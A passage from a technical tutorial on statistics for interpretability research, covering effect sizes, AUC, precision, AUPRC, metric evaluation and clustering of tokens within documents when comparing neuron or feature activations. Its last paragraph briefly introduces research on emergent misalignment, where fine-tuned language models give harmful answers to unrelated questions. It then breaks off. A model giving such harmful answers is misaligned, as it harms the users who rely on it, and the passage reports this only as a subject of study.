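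Some definitions of the AUC leave out ties, which greatly changes the result for sparse units. *Not normal*, a simulation study of effect sizes for skewed psychological data, divides the number of pairs in which the first group is higher by the number of pairs that are not tied. If an SAE feature fires on 30% of relevant tokens and 2% of irrelevant ones, with the same distribution of strengths whenever it fires, both activations are zero in about 69% of pairs. The AUC is then 0.64 with ties counted as half and 0.95 with ties left out.

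### How often the unit fires

For a feature like this, the odds ratio is easier to interpret. If $p_1$ and $p_0$ are the shares of relevant and irrelevant tokens on which the feature fires, then

$$\mathrm{OR} = \frac{p_1/(1-p_1)}{p_0/(1-p_0)} = \frac{0.30/0.70}{0.02/0.98} = 21.$$

The firing rate is 30% on relevant tokens and 2% on other tokens. The odds of firing are therefore 21 times as high on relevant tokens, but the AUC is only 0.64. *As easy as APC* (2021), a paper on time-series prediction, includes a formula for yes-or-no predictions that gives the same AUC: $(1 + 0.30 - 0.02)/2 = 0.64$.

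A useless feature can also have a high odds ratio. If a feature fires on 0.3% of relevant tokens and 0.01% of irrelevant ones, its odds ratio is about 30, but it misses 997 of every 1,000 relevant tokens. The ratio should therefore be reported with both firing rates. The odds ratio also ignores how strongly the feature fires. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (2026), for this or a similar reason, describes each SAE feature by the share of tokens on which it fires and its mean activation when it does.

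Salgado (2018), in *Transforming the Area under the Normal Curve (AUC) into Cohen’s d*, published tables that convert an AUC into $d$, a correlation or an odds ratio, but such conversions depend on the shape of the distributions. For the sparse feature, the usual formulas convert an AUC of 0.64 into a $d$ of about 0.5 and an odds ratio of about 2.5. If the feature always fires with the same strength, however, its actual $d$ is 1.83 and its odds ratio is 21.

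### Distance between distributions, and correlation

The Wasserstein distance measures how far, on average, activations would have to move to turn one group's distribution into the other's:

$$W = \int \lvert F_1(x) - F_0(x)\rvert\,dx$$

The Wasserstein distance $W$ is the total area between the two cumulative distributions, whereas the Kolmogorov-Smirnov statistic is only the largest gap between them. If one group is a shifted copy of the other, $W$ equals the size of the difference in means. $W$ can also be large when the means are equal, and is about 1.6 for $N(0,1)$ and $N(0,9)$. It is never negative, so it doesn't show which group is more active. It is also above zero in any real sample, even if the groups don't differ. With the group sizes of the invented data set, samples from two identical normal distributions give about 0.04 standard deviations on average. A researcher can estimate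 this baseline by shuffling the labels and recomputing $W$.

The Pearson correlation between the activation and a label of 0 or 1 shows how well a straight line predicts one from the other. In large samples,

$$r = \frac{d}{\sqrt{d^2 + \frac{1}{p(1-p)}}},$$

where $p$ is the share of tokens that are relevant. A unit with $d = 2.33$ has a correlation of 0.31 in the invented data set, where $p$ is 0.02, and 0.76 in a sample with equal groups. Correlations from data sets with different shares of relevant tokens are therefore not comparable.

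### Precision when relevant tokens are rare

The unit with $d = 2.33$ has an AUC of 0.95 if both groups are normal with equal variances, which suggests very good separation. But if a researcher uses it as a detector, a threshold that catches 800 of the 1,000 relevant tokens also catches 6.8% of the irrelevant ones, or about 3,400 tokens. Only about 19% of the tokens above that threshold are relevant.

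In general, if the threshold catches a share $R$ of relevant tokens and a share $A$ of irrelevant ones,

$$\text{precision} = \frac{pR}{pR + (1-p)A}.$$

With 1,000 tokens in each group, the same threshold would have a precision of 92%, but the AUC and the odds ratio would not change. Precision measured on a balanced sample is therefore a poor estimate of precision on ordinary text unless the researcher recalculates it with the real value of $p$.

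Saito and Rehmsmeier (2015), in *The Precision-Recall Plot Is More Informative than the ROC Plot*, trace the problem to an intuitive but wrong reading of specificity, the share of irrelevant tokens correctly left out. Here the 7% of the 49,000 irrelevant tokens that are wrongly included still outnumber the whole relevant group several times over, even though a specificity of 93% sounds high.

The table compares this unit, at the threshold that catches 800 relevant tokens, with the sparse feature. TP is the number of relevant tokens on which the unit fires, or exceeds the threshold. FP is the number of irrelevant tokens on which it does so, and FN is the number of relevant tokens it misses.

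| Measure | Formula | What it shows | $d = 2.33$ | Sparse feature |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Precision | TP / (TP + FP) | Share of firings that are relevant | 0.19 | 0.23 |
| Recall | TP / (TP + FN) | Share of relevant tokens caught | 0.80 | 0.30 |
| F1 | 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN) | Harmonic mean of precision and recall | 0.31 | 0.26 |
| Intersection over union (IoU) | TP / (TP + FP + FN) | Overlap between firings and relevant tokens | 0.18 | 0.15 |

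The sparse feature has higher precision than the first unit despite its much lower AUC. This comparison is unfair to the first unit because its threshold catches more relevant tokens. With a higher threshold that catches only 300 relevant tokens, as the sparse feature's does, the first unit's precision is 74%. F1 and IoU always rank units in the same order, since F1 equals $2\,\mathrm{IoU}/(1+\mathrm{IoU})$, so reporting one is enough.

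### What counts as a large effect

By convention, a $d$ of 0.2 is small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large. *Calculating and reporting effect sizes to facilitate cumulative science* calls these values arbitrary and recommends them only for findings so new that nothing comparable exists. It notes that an intervention with a $d$ of 0.1 could matter a great deal if it reliably reduced suicides. Interpretability papers still use the labels; for example, *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?* describes average values of 0.675 to 1.043 among its selected features as medium to large.

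The effect-size labels greatly overstate how well a difference picks out rare tokens. The table is based on normal distributions with equal variances and a threshold that catches 800 of the 1,000 relevant tokens in the invented data set.

| $d$ | AUC | Irrelevant tokens caught | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.56 | 36,200 | 2.2% |
| 0.5 | 0.64 | 31,100 | 2.5% |
| 0.8 | 0.71 | 25,300 | 3.1% |
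| 2.33 | 0.95 | 3,400 | 19% |
| 3 | 0.98 | 760 | 51% |
| 4 | 0.998 | 39 | 95% |

Choosing tokens at random would give a precision of 2%, so a "large" effect of 0.8 is barely better than guessing. The AUC is also hard to interpret near the top of its range, where an increase from 0.98 to 0.998 looks small but nearly doubles the precision.

A difference can matter even when precision is low, because a unit that is slightly more active on relevant tokens may be one of many that together carry the signal. Whether a $d$ of 0.8 is large therefore depends on the claim. It would be weak support for calling the unit an induction detector, but might be enough to say that the unit's activity is related to induction.

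### The area under the precision-recall curve

The AUPRC is the area under the curve of precision against recall, and it summarises precision over all thresholds. A unit with no relation to relevance has an AUPRC equal to $p$, which is 0.02 in the invented data set. The unit with $d = 2.33$ has an AUPRC of about 0.51, and the sparse feature has about 0.08.

Many authors recommend the AUPRC over the AUC whenever one group is rare, and *As easy as APC* calls it arguably the most appropriate measure in that case. McDermott, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *A Closer Look at AUROC and AUPRC under Class Imbalance*, reject this as a general rule. They searched over 1.5 million papers and found 424 that made the claim, of which 167 cited no source for it.

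Their argument begins with two formulas. Let $t$ be the activation on a randomly chosen relevant token, $A(t)$ the share of irrelevant tokens above $t$, and $Q(t)$ the share of all tokens above $t$. Then

$$\mathrm{AUC} = 1 - \mathbb{E}\big[A(t)\big], \qquad \mathrm{AUPRC} = 1 - (1-p)\,\mathbb{E}\!\left[\frac{A(t)}{Q(t)}\right].$$

The only difference that depends on the unit is the division by $Q(t)$. Few tokens lie above a high threshold, so $Q(t)$ is small there and false alarms lower the AUPRC more. Suppose a relevant token ranks just below an irrelevant one and the two swap places. The AUC rises by the same amount anywhere in the ranking, but the AUPRC rises more near the top.

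McDermott and colleagues therefore recommend the AUC for comparisons with no particular use in mind, or when misses are serious errors, and the AUPRC when false alarms are serious errors and only the top-ranked cases are followed up. The case for the AUPRC applies to a researcher who interprets a unit by reading the texts on which it is most active.

They also show that choosing by AUPRC can favour subgroups in which positive cases are common. In one simulation, 5% of one group and 1% of the other were positive. Using AUPRC to choose among random changes to the ranking improved the ranking within the first group and made it worse within the second. Similarly, if induction is more common in computer code than in prose, selecting units by AUPRC may favour those that work well on code.

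### Testing the measures themselves

Oikarinen, Yan and Weng (2025), in *Evaluating Neuron Explanations*, tested 18 metrics for scoring explanations of units, such as "this neuron responds to pets". In their framework, NeuronEval, each evaluation uses a metric to compare two lists of numbers, one with the unit's activation on every input and one showing whether the concept is present.

They started from the correct labels for each unit and damaged them in two ways:

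1. **Missing labels.** They removed half of the positive labels at random. This imitates an explanation that is too narrow, such as "dog" for a neuron that responds to all pets.
2. **Extra labels.** They added random positive labels until there were twice as many. This imitates an explanation that is too broad, such as "animal".

A useful metric should give the damaged labels a lower score. Oikarinen and colleagues put all metrics on a scale from 0 to 1 and counted the share of units for which the score fell by more than 0.001. A metric passed if the average share was above 90% in every test.

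They ran the tests in eight settings, six with image models and two with language models. The image-model units were final-layer and hidden neurons in classifiers, neurons trained to represent named features of birds, and linear probes for the same features. The language models were GPT-2 small and GPT-2 XL, tested with 204,800 tokens of web text. Their units were the outputs for the 500 most common tokens, each of which should be high when its token comes next. They also simulated ideal units that fire exactly when the concept is present, at frequencies from about one in two to one in 10,000.

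The metric names are easy to misread because papers differ in what they treat as the truth. Oikarinen and colleagues treat the activation as the truth and the token label as a prediction of it, a legitimate choice that they explain in an appendix. Treating the label as the truth instead swaps precision and recall, and turns what they call "inverse AUC" into the ordinary AUC. The same three authors used this opposite convention in another paper that year.

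| Name in NeuronEval | Name with the label as truth | Missing labels | Extra labels | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation | Correlation | 99.4% | 99.9% | Pass |
| Cosine similarity | Cosine similarity | 99.5% | 99.3% | Pass |
| F1 | F1 | 93.7% | 99.8% | Pass |
| IoU | IoU | 93.6% | 99.8% | Pass |
| AUPRC | AUPRC with roles reversed | 95.6% | 99.5% | Pass |
| Inverse AUPRC | AUPRC | 99.2% | 95.6% | Borderline |
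| Inverse AUC | AUC | 52.8% | 100% | Fail |
| AUC | AUC with roles reversed | 95.0% | 59.2% | Fail |
| Mean activation difference | Difference in means | 59.8% | 99.3% | Fail |
| Precision | Recall | 45.7% | 99.8% | Fail |
| Recall | Precision | 98.7% | 0% | Fail |
| Accuracy | Accuracy | 23.8% | 70.4% | Fail |

The percentages are averages over the eight settings, and results varied between them. For example, F1 and IoU detected missing labels for only 57% of the final-layer neurons in one image classifier. The AUPRC is borderline because it failed only in the simulation, when half of all inputs contained the concept. That failure is not a concern when relevant tokens are rare.

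Of the other six metrics, two versions of balanced accuracy and the rank correlation failed. Both kinds of correlation also failed when the unit's strongest activations made up half of the sample, a common way to reduce labelling. A measure based on mutual information gave mixed results, depending on its settings.

The AUC and the difference in means fail because active tokens in a large irrelevant group barely change them. Suppose a unit fires with strength 1 on exactly the 1,000 relevant tokens of the invented data set. Removing half of the labels moves 500 active tokens into the irrelevant group, which then has 49,500 tokens. The group's mean activation rises from 0 to only 0.01, so the difference in means falls from 1 to 0.99 and the AUC from 1 to 0.995. The IoU falls to 0.5, F1 to 0.67 and the correlation to 0.70.

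The drop in AUC shrinks as the concept becomes rarer. At a concept frequency of 2%, the drop is 0.005, which would still exceed the cut-off of 0.001, but at 0.1% it is only 0.00025. The failure therefore depends on how rare the concept is, and Oikarinen and colleagues attribute most failures to rare concepts.

In a second experiment, Oikarinen and colleagues used units whose correct explanation is known and checked whether each metric scored correct explanations above wrong ones. They summarised the result as an area between 0 and 1. Averaged over ten settings, correlation scored 0.88, F1 and IoU each scored 0.81, the ordinary AUC 0.76, the difference in means 0.70 and the ordinary AUPRC 0.69. The order was different on GPT-2 small, where correlation scored 0.99, the AUPRC 0.93, the difference in means 0.90 and the AUC 0.73.

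Cosine similarity came second overall, but it is highly sensitive to constant offsets in the activations. When Oikarinen and colleagues added 1 to every activation of one set of units, its score on this test fell below 0.05, while all other metrics were unaffected. Coordinates of the residual stream often have a large constant part, so cosine similarity is a poor choice for them.

Papers since then have used different measures. *NeuronScope* (2026) scores explanations of language-model neurons by correlation, which passed both tests. *Contrastive Semantic Projection* (2026) still reports mean activation and AUC for image neurons, along with a correlation. It notes that mean activation alone doesn't show whether a neuron is specific to a concept.

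### From scoring explanations to comparing two groups

NeuronEval compares possible labels for a fixed unit. When we compare relevant and irrelevant tokens, the labels are already fixed, and we measure how much the activations differ. A measure that is bad at choosing between labels can still describe that difference correctly.

The missing-labels test penalises the difference in means and the AUC for a property that is useful here. Both stay almost the same when a labelling rule misses half of the relevant tokens but makes no false alarms, as the formula with PPV and NPV showed. This is an advantage if the researcher knows that the rule is incomplete. Oikarinen and colleagues call this insensitivity desirable for images generated from a prompt, where other images may show the same concept without a label, though they would not rely on these metrics alone.

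Their warning does apply when a researcher goes from claiming that a unit is more active on relevant tokens to claiming that it detects them. Suppose a unit fires on all 1,000 relevant tokens and on 1,000 others. The AUC is 0.99 and the difference in means is 0.98 of its maximum, but half of the tokens the unit fires on are irrelevant. Precision, F1 and IoU all reveal this. A claim of detection therefore needs more than the AUC. It also needs at least the precision, calculated with the real share of relevant tokens.

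The evidence for language models is also narrower than it looks from the number of settings, because the GPT-2 units were outputs that predict particular tokens, not neurons or SAE features inside the network. The simulation and the arithmetic still apply to any unit, because they depend only on how often it fires. Passing the tests is only a minimum requirement for a good metric, as Oikarinen and colleagues say.

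### Intervals for effect sizes

An effect size is an estimate and needs a confidence interval. For $d$, with equal variances and large samples, the standard error is approximately

$$\sqrt{\frac{n_1+n_0}{n_1 n_0} + \frac{d^2}{2(n_1+n_0)}}.$$

For $d = 2.33$ in the invented data set, this gives a 95% interval from 2.27 to 2.39. The formula is inaccurate when the two groups of tokens have different spreads. For the unit with $N(0,1)$ on irrelevant tokens and $N(2,9)$ on relevant ones, it gives a standard error of 0.032, but the correct value is about 0.089.

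For the AUC, the standard error from the Brunner-Munzel test gives an interval from 0.944 to 0.956 for the same $d = 2.33$ unit. An interval for the odds ratio is easiest to calculate on the logarithmic scale. The standard error of $\ln \mathrm{OR}$ is the square root of the sum of $1/n$ over the four counts, here 300, 700, 980 and 48,020. Exponentiating the endpoints gives an interval from about 18 to 24 around the odds ratio of 21.

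Yan, Oikarinen and Weng (2025), in *Faithful and Stable Neuron Explanations for Trustworthy Mechanistic Interpretability*, give more cautious limits that hold for any shape of distribution. With probability at least $1-\delta$, the estimated AUC is within

$$\sqrt{\frac{\ln(2/\delta)}{2p(1-p)n}}$$

of the true value, where $n$ is the total number of tokens. For the invented data set and $\delta = 0.05$, this is 0.043, about seven times the half-width of the ordinary interval. The limit widens as $p$ falls, and in their simulations the AUC was indeed slow to settle when a concept was present in only 0.1% of inputs. Plain accuracy settled fastest. That is no reason to use it, since a unit that never fires has an accuracy of 98% in the invented data set.

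The sample size for precision is the number of tokens on which the unit fires. If a feature fires on only 20 of 50,000 tokens, Yan and colleagues' limit on the error in its precision is 0.30 in either direction.

When no formula fits, the researcher can use the bootstrap, which means drawing a new sample of the same size from the data with replacement, recalculating the effect size, and repeating this a few thousand times. The middle 95% of the results form an approximate 95% confidence interval. Like the formulas, the bootstrap assumes independent observations, so when tokens share documents, the researcher should draw whole documents instead of individual tokens.

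## Tokens from the same text are not independent

The standard errors and p-values so far assume that every token is an independent observation. Tokens from one document break this assumption because they share a subject, vocabulary and style. A unit that responds to legal language, for example, will be more active throughout a court ruling than throughout a recipe. Attention makes activations within a document more alike still by copying information from earlier tokens to later ones. For this reason, Song, Li and colleagues (2026) use the document as their unit of analysis in *A phase diagram for training and inference in language models*.

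Treating related observations as independent is called pseudoreplication. It usually doesn't change the estimated difference but makes its standard error wrong, so researchers can't detect the problem from the estimate alone.

*Does the LM Head Create a Harmful Gradient Bottleneck?* (Murugan, 2026) gives an extreme example from model training. Small models had to learn which symbol goes with which, and every model saw each symbol 128 times. Accuracy was 100% when the 128 occurrences came from separate sequences, but 26.6% when they came from two sequences that each repeated the symbol 64 times. In ordinary text, additional tokens from the same text do add some information, and how much depends on how strongly the tokens resemble one another.

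### Measuring the resemblance

A simple model splits the activation of token $i$ in document $k$ into three parts:

$$x_{ik} = \mu + b_k + e_{ik}$$

Here $\mu$ is the overall mean, $b_k$ is the amount by which the whole document lies above or below it, and $e_{ik}$ is the noise of the individual token. If $b_k$ has variance $\sigma_b^2$ and $e_{ik}$ has variance $\sigma_e^2$, the correlation between two tokens of the same document is

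$$\rho = \frac{\sigma_b^2}{\sigma_b^2+\sigma_e^2}.$$

This intraclass correlation is also the share of the total variance that lies between documents. Researchers can estimate it by taking the variance of the document means, subtracting the part due to token noise, and dividing by the total variance.

Measurements by Song and colleagues give a rough idea of how strongly activations from the same text are correlated. They passed 96 long documents through eight trained models and compared each document's mean activation vector with the mean of the others. Their typical values for the later layers imply that about 9% of the variance lies between documents. Documents become easier to tell apart in deeper layers, so the correlation probably rises with depth. These figures describe whole vectors, and the correlation for a single unit can be much higher or lower.

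For an SAE feature, the researcher can look at firing instead. *Beyond Token Scale* counts how often a feature fires in both of two adjacent chunks of a document and subtracts the rate for pairs from different documents. The same idea works for tokens. Suppose a feature fires on 2% of tokens. Two tokens from different documents then both activate it in 0.04% of pairs. If two tokens from the same document do so in 0.14% of pairs, the correlation is

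$$\rho = \frac{0.0014-0.0004}{0.02\times 0.98} \approx 0.05.$$

The pairs should come from anywhere in the document, because neighbouring tokens usually resemble each other more than distant ones.

### When whole documents are relevant or irrelevant

In some comparisons, every token of a document has the same label. This happens when a researcher compares mathematical proofs with news articles, or prompts that require a skill with prompts that do not. The variance of one document's mean over $m$ tokens is then

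$$\sigma_b^2 + \frac{\sigma_e^2}{m} = \frac{\sigma^2}{m}\big[1+(m-1)\rho\big],$$

where $\sigma^2$ is the total variance. Independent tokens would give $\sigma^2/m$. The factor in square brackets is the design effect, and dividing the number of tokens by it gives the effective sample size.

With 500 tokens per document and a correlation of 0.05, the design effect is about 26, so the 50,000 tokens in the invented data set would provide as much information as about 1,900 independent tokens. The table shows how often a test that assumes independent tokens gives p < 0.05 when the true difference is zero.

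| Correlation $\rho$ | Design effect | Effective number of tokens | False positives |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 50,000 | 5% |
| 0.001 | 1.5 | 33,400 | 11% |
| 0.01 | 6.0 | 8,300 | 42% |
| 0.05 | 26 | 1,900 | 70% |
| 0.09 | 46 | 1,100 | 77% |

A correlation of 0.01 would be hard to see in a plot, yet it produces false positives in two out of five tests.

Using longer documents adds little to the effective sample size. A document of any length counts as at most $1/\rho$ independent tokens, which is 20 for a correlation of 0.05. If the correlation stayed the same, doubling the length of all 100 documents would raise the effective sample size only from about 1,930 to 1,960, while doubling the number of documents would double it.

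Repeated labels from the same model are not independent either. *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025) had language models rate each item ten times. On one benchmark, the ten ratings were equivalent to between 1.07 and 1.81 independent ratings, depending on the model and the prompt. Asking the same model to label a token repeatedly therefore does little to correct its mistakes.

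Unequal document lengths make the problem worse, because long documents contribute more pairs of related tokens. Noonan (2026), in *The Exceedance Design Effect*, replaces $m$ in the formula with $\sum m_k^2/\sum m_k$, where $m_k$ is the length of document $k$. If half of the documents had 100 tokens and half had 900, the average length would still be 500, but the replacement for $m$ would be 820, and the design effect would rise from 26 to 42.

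The correlation has to be estimated within each group of documents, relevant and irrelevant, because pooling the groups counts the difference under study as ordinary variation between documents. *Who Gets Named* (2026), a study of when language models name individual people in their answers, reports a design effect of 3.83 within groups for one comparison and 5.35 when the groups were pooled. Across that study, 2,400 answers carried about as much information as 407 independent ones.

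The effective sample size also depends on the statistic being estimated. In one collection of documents, Noonan found that 1,000 observations were equivalent to about 217 independent ones for estimating the median and 621 for estimating the 95th percentile. For a cut-off, the effective sample size depends on whether observations from the same document tend to fall on the same side of it, which can differ from the correlation of the values themselves. In a set of reading questions grouped by paragraph, the scores had a correlation of about zero, but the correlation for being above the 90th percentile was 0.064. For firing rates or precision, the researcher should therefore calculate $\rho$ from whether the unit fires rather than from its activation.

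An effective sample size describes the variance of an estimate. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, warns against using it in an exact formula for proportions, because such a formula requires a whole number of independent trials. In that case, it is safer to model the dependence itself, for example with a beta-binomial.

### When every document contains both kinds of token

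The invented data set has 10 relevant and 490 irrelevant tokens in every document. If activations are higher throughout a document, the averages for relevant and irrelevant tokens both rise, so the effect cancels when one is subtracted from the other. But the difference may still vary between documents. For example, a candidate induction head may respond strongly to repeated names in a news story and weakly to repeated symbols in code.

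To allow for this, let the effect of relevance in document $k$ be $\beta + s_k$, where $\beta$ is the average effect and $s_k$ has variance $\sigma_s^2$. With $m_1$ relevant and $m_0$ irrelevant tokens, the difference between the two means in document $k$ is

$$D_k = \beta + s_k + \bar e_{1k} - \bar e_{0k}.$$

The document's general level $b_k$ has cancelled. If the token noise is independent, its two averages have variances $\sigma_e^2/m_1$ and $\sigma_e^2/m_0$, and these add to the variance of $s_k$. Averaging over $K$ independent documents divides the sum by $K$:

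$$\mathrm{Var}(\bar D) = \frac{1}{K}\left[\sigma_s^2 + \sigma_e^2\left(\frac{1}{m_1}+\frac{1}{m_0}\right)\right]$$

Suppose token noise has variance 0.95 and the documents' general levels have variance 0.05, so the correlation is again 0.05. If the effect is the same in every document, the correct standard error is 0.031. The naive calculation gives 0.032, which is slightly too large because it includes variation between documents that has cancelled out.

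Now suppose the effect varies between documents with a standard deviation of 0.5. The correct standard error rises to 0.059, but the naive one rises only to 0.036. If the average effect were zero, the naive test would give a significant result about 24% of the time. An observed difference of 0.1 standard deviations, which had a z-score of 3.1 when all tokens counted as independent, now has a z-score of 1.7. Its 95% interval runs from about −0.02 to 0.22.

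Applying the design effect of 26 here would raise the naive standard error from 0.032 to 0.163, about five times too large when the effect is constant. *Who Gets Named* compares language models that all answered the same prompts, so differences between prompts cancel. The study therefore shuffles outcomes within each prompt instead of applying the design effect.

Sampling more tokens from each document reduces only the token noise. With 1,000 relevant tokens in total and an effect variance of 0.25, the standard error depends heavily on how those tokens are spread across 500-token documents.

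| Documents | Relevant tokens in each | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 20 | 0.077 |
| 100 | 10 | 0.059 |
| 1,000 | 1 | 0.035 |

$\sigma_s^2$ belongs in the standard error if the researcher wants to generalise to other documents of the same kind, since a new sample would contain different effects, but not if the claim concerns only these 100 documents. Claims about what a unit does are almost always meant to extend beyond the sample, so they usually require it. *GYROval* (Didenko, Shabanova and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of cultural values in language models, summarises a related argument from econometrics that the need for clustering depends on how researchers sampled the data and assigned the treatment, not just on correlation within groups.

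### One difference per document

The simplest remedy turns each document into one observation:

1. Average the unit's activation over the relevant tokens of each document, and separately over the irrelevant ones.
2. Subtract the second average from the first.
3. Apply a one-sample t-test to the resulting differences, with $K-1$ degrees of freedom.

In the invented data set, this leaves 100 differences. Their spread includes token noise and variation in the effect, so the researcher does not have to estimate the two separately. Tokens within a document may depend on one another in any way, as long as the documents are independent. When each document is entirely relevant or entirely irrelevant, the researcher takes one mean per document and compares the two sets of means with Welch's test.

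The same approach works for other measures. To compare ranks, the researcher can calculate an AUC for each document from its 4,900 pairs of relevant and irrelevant tokens, then average the AUCs over documents. The average describes how well the unit separates relevant from irrelevant tokens within a text. It can differ from the pooled AUC, which also compares tokens from different texts.

Giving every document equal weight can change the estimated effect when some documents have more relevant tokens than others. Suppose 50 documents have 2 relevant tokens each and no effect, while another 50 have 18 each and an effect of 0.5. The average effect is 0.25 per document but 0.45 per relevant token. Both averages are correct, so the researcher should say which one the claim is about. Documents without relevant tokens are excluded because the difference can't be computed for them.

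### Clustered standard errors and the cluster bootstrap

A researcher who wants the token-weighted difference can keep all tokens and correct the standard error. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends clustered standard errors, a method from the social sciences, for language-model benchmarks whose questions come in groups. For the mean score $\bar s$ over $n$ questions, where $s_q$ is the score on question $q$ and $g$ runs over the groups, the formula amounts to

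$$\mathrm{SE}^2 = \frac{1}{n^2}\sum_{g}\Big[\sum_{q\in g}(s_q-\bar s)\Big]^2.$$

Multiplying out the square gives the squared deviations of individual questions, which make up the ordinary variance, plus the products of deviations for pairs of different questions in the same group. If questions in a group tend to be high or low together, these products are mostly positive and the standard error grows. If the questions are unrelated, the products average out to about zero.

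The correction can be large. Miller reports that on two reading tests, clustering by passage multiplied the standard error by 3.05 for DROP, which has many questions per passage, but by only 1.10 for RACE-H. The factor was 1.88 for MGSM, which contains the same math problems in several languages.

To compare two groups of tokens, the researcher first subtracts each token's own group mean from its activation. Writing $R_k$ and $I_k$ for the relevant and irrelevant tokens of document $k$,

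$$\mathrm{SE}^2 = \sum_{k=1}^{K}\left[\frac{1}{n_1}\sum_{i\in R_k}(x_i-\bar x_1) - \frac{1}{n_0}\sum_{j\in I_k}(x_j-\bar x_0)\right]^2.$$

When all documents have the same numbers of relevant and irrelevant tokens, this equals the standard error from the document differences except for a factor of $\sqrt{(K-1)/K}$. With 100 documents, the two differ by half a percent.

The cluster bootstrap resamples whole documents instead of tokens. Each drawn document keeps all of its tokens, and a document drawn twice counts as two documents. This method is useful for measures whose standard errors have no convenient formula, such as the pooled AUC or the AUPRC.

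Some researchers also resample within the groups they have drawn. *Structure, Association, and Decision Value* (2026), which uses a model's internal activations to estimate the difficulty of texts in African languages, draws languages, then examples within each language. The second step changes little when each language has many examples, but it would count the token noise twice if each document had only ten relevant tokens. In the invented data set with a constant effect, the estimated standard error would rise from 0.031 to about 0.044.

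### Mixed-effects models

A mixed-effects model estimates the average effect and the variation between documents together:

$$x_{ik} = \mu + b_k + (\beta + s_k)L_{ik} + e_{ik}$$

$L_{ik}$ is 1 for a relevant token and 0 for an irrelevant one. Statisticians call $b_k$ a random intercept and $s_k$ a random slope. The model gives less weight to documents with few relevant tokens, and it can include further levels, such as documents grouped by author.

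Leaving out the random slope can make the standard error much too small. A model with only a random intercept allows documents to differ in their general level but assumes that relevance has the same effect in all of them. If the effect's variance across documents is really 0.25, the standard error from this model is about 0.031 instead of 0.059. When the true average effect is zero, the test then rejects zero about 30% of the time, more often than the naive test does.

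The usual mixed model also assumes that the noise and the document effects are normally distributed. Neurons with heavy-tailed activations and SAE features that are mostly zero violate that assumption badly. For these units, document differences or the cluster bootstrap are easier to defend, at least when many documents contribute.

### Shuffling labels within documents

A permutation test can account for the dependence between tokens in the same document by shuffling labels only within each document. Each document then keeps its 10 relevant labels, so differences in the documents' general activation levels cannot produce a significant result.

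Bayram (2026), in *Does Rope Prevent or Degrade Retrieval Heads?*, used this kind of restricted shuffle on attention heads rather than tokens. Bayram tested whether the query weights of retrieval heads, which copy information from far back in the text, were larger or smaller than those of other heads in four models. Heads in the same layer are not independent because they share the same input, so Bayram shuffled the labels "retrieval" and "non-retrieval" within each layer.

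In LLaMA-2-7B, retrieval heads had larger weights than other heads, with a Cohen's $d$ of 0.47. A test that treated all 1,024 heads as independent gave a p-value of $7\times10^{-6}$, while the restricted shuffle, which keeps the number of retrieval heads in each layer fixed, gave 0.43. Bayram describes the first result as pseudoreplication, but the location of the heads may explain more of the gap between the two p-values. If retrieval heads are mostly in layers where all heads have large weights, the shuffled labels also produce a large difference in weights.

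The result for LLaMA-3.1-8B supports this reading. The difference was small ($d = 0.07$), but the p-value was 0.9998, which suggests that almost every shuffle produced a larger difference than the real labels did. That would be very unlikely if the shuffled differences were centred on zero. The retrieval heads therefore seem to have had smaller weights than their layers would predict, which is consistent with the negative correlation (−0.15) after adjusting for layer. The study counts this model as showing no effect. Subtracting each layer's average before the comparison would have removed the ambiguity.

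The invented data set avoids this problem because every document has the same number of relevant tokens. In ordinary text that number varies, so the researcher should base the test statistic on differences within documents.

Shuffling within documents tests the null hypothesis that relevance makes no difference in any document. If the effect is positive in some documents and negative in others, the test can reject even though the average effect is zero. With an effect variance of 0.25, it does so about 30% of the time. Such a rejection is correct for these documents but does not support a claim about the average effect in new ones. To test the average, the researcher can randomly reverse the signs of the 100 document differences, as in the paired permutation test. This sign-flip test assumes that the differences are symmetric around zero under the null hypothesis.

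Shuffling the labels also fails to account for the correlation between neighbouring tokens. Relevant tokens often come in runs, because a repeated phrase contains several repeated words, and activations at adjacent positions tend to be similar. Shuffling breaks up these runs. Suppose the 10 relevant tokens in each document are consecutive, and the correlation between two tokens' activations is 0.5 for neighbours and halves with each further step. The mean activation over the run then has 2.6 times the variance it would have if the tokens were independent. The shuffled labels don't reproduce this extra variance, so the test rejects a true null hypothesis about 22% of the time.

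Shifting all the labels in a document by the same random number of positions keeps the runs intact. But it assumes that activations behave similarly at all positions, which is false for the first token and doubtful elsewhere. The sign-flip test on document differences needs no assumption about how neighbouring tokens within a document are related.

The table shows the results for the invented data set when the effect has a mean of zero and a variance of 0.25, and the token noise is independent.

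| Method | Standard error it uses | False positives |
|---|---|---|
| All tokens independent | 0.036 | 24% |
| Mixed model with random intercept only | 0.031 | 30% |
| Shuffling within documents | 0.031 | 30% |
| Document differences, clustered errors or cluster bootstrap | 0.059 | About 5% |
| Mixed model with random intercept and slope | 0.059 | About 5% |

### Too few documents

Clustered standard errors and the cluster bootstrap need many clusters, because they use the sampled documents to estimate the variation between documents. Didenko and colleagues cite about 50 clusters as a common minimum. They report that with 11 to 20 clusters, tests at the 0.05 level give false positives 8% to 12% of the time.

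The t-test on document differences works better with few documents because its critical value rises as the number of documents falls. With ten documents it is 2.26 instead of 1.96. The differences need to be roughly normal, which is hard to check with only ten.

With few documents, a sign-flip test may be unable to reject the null hypothesis at the 0.05 level. Five differences allow only 32 combinations of signs, so the smallest possible two-sided p-value is 2/32, or 0.0625. With eight differences, the smallest is about 0.008.

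Sparse features can have this problem even in a large data set. Suppose an SAE feature fires on 30 relevant tokens and nowhere else, and all 30 are in three documents about the same football match. Then 97 of the 100 per-document differences are zero. Reversing the sign of a zero changes nothing, so the smallest possible p-value is 2/8, or 0.25. Researchers should report the number of documents in which a feature fires alongside the number of tokens.

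The shortage is also severe when each label applies to a whole document. For example, 1,000 relevant tokens could come from just two 500-token documents, which are too few for any correction to reliably estimate how much relevant documents vary.

### Prompts as the unit in a study of misalignment

Language models fine-tuned on a narrow kind of bad material, such as insecure code, sometimes start giving harmful answers to unrelated questions, which is called emergent misalignment. In *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, Nadaf (2026) traces it to a small set of directions in the residual stream of one model, Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct.

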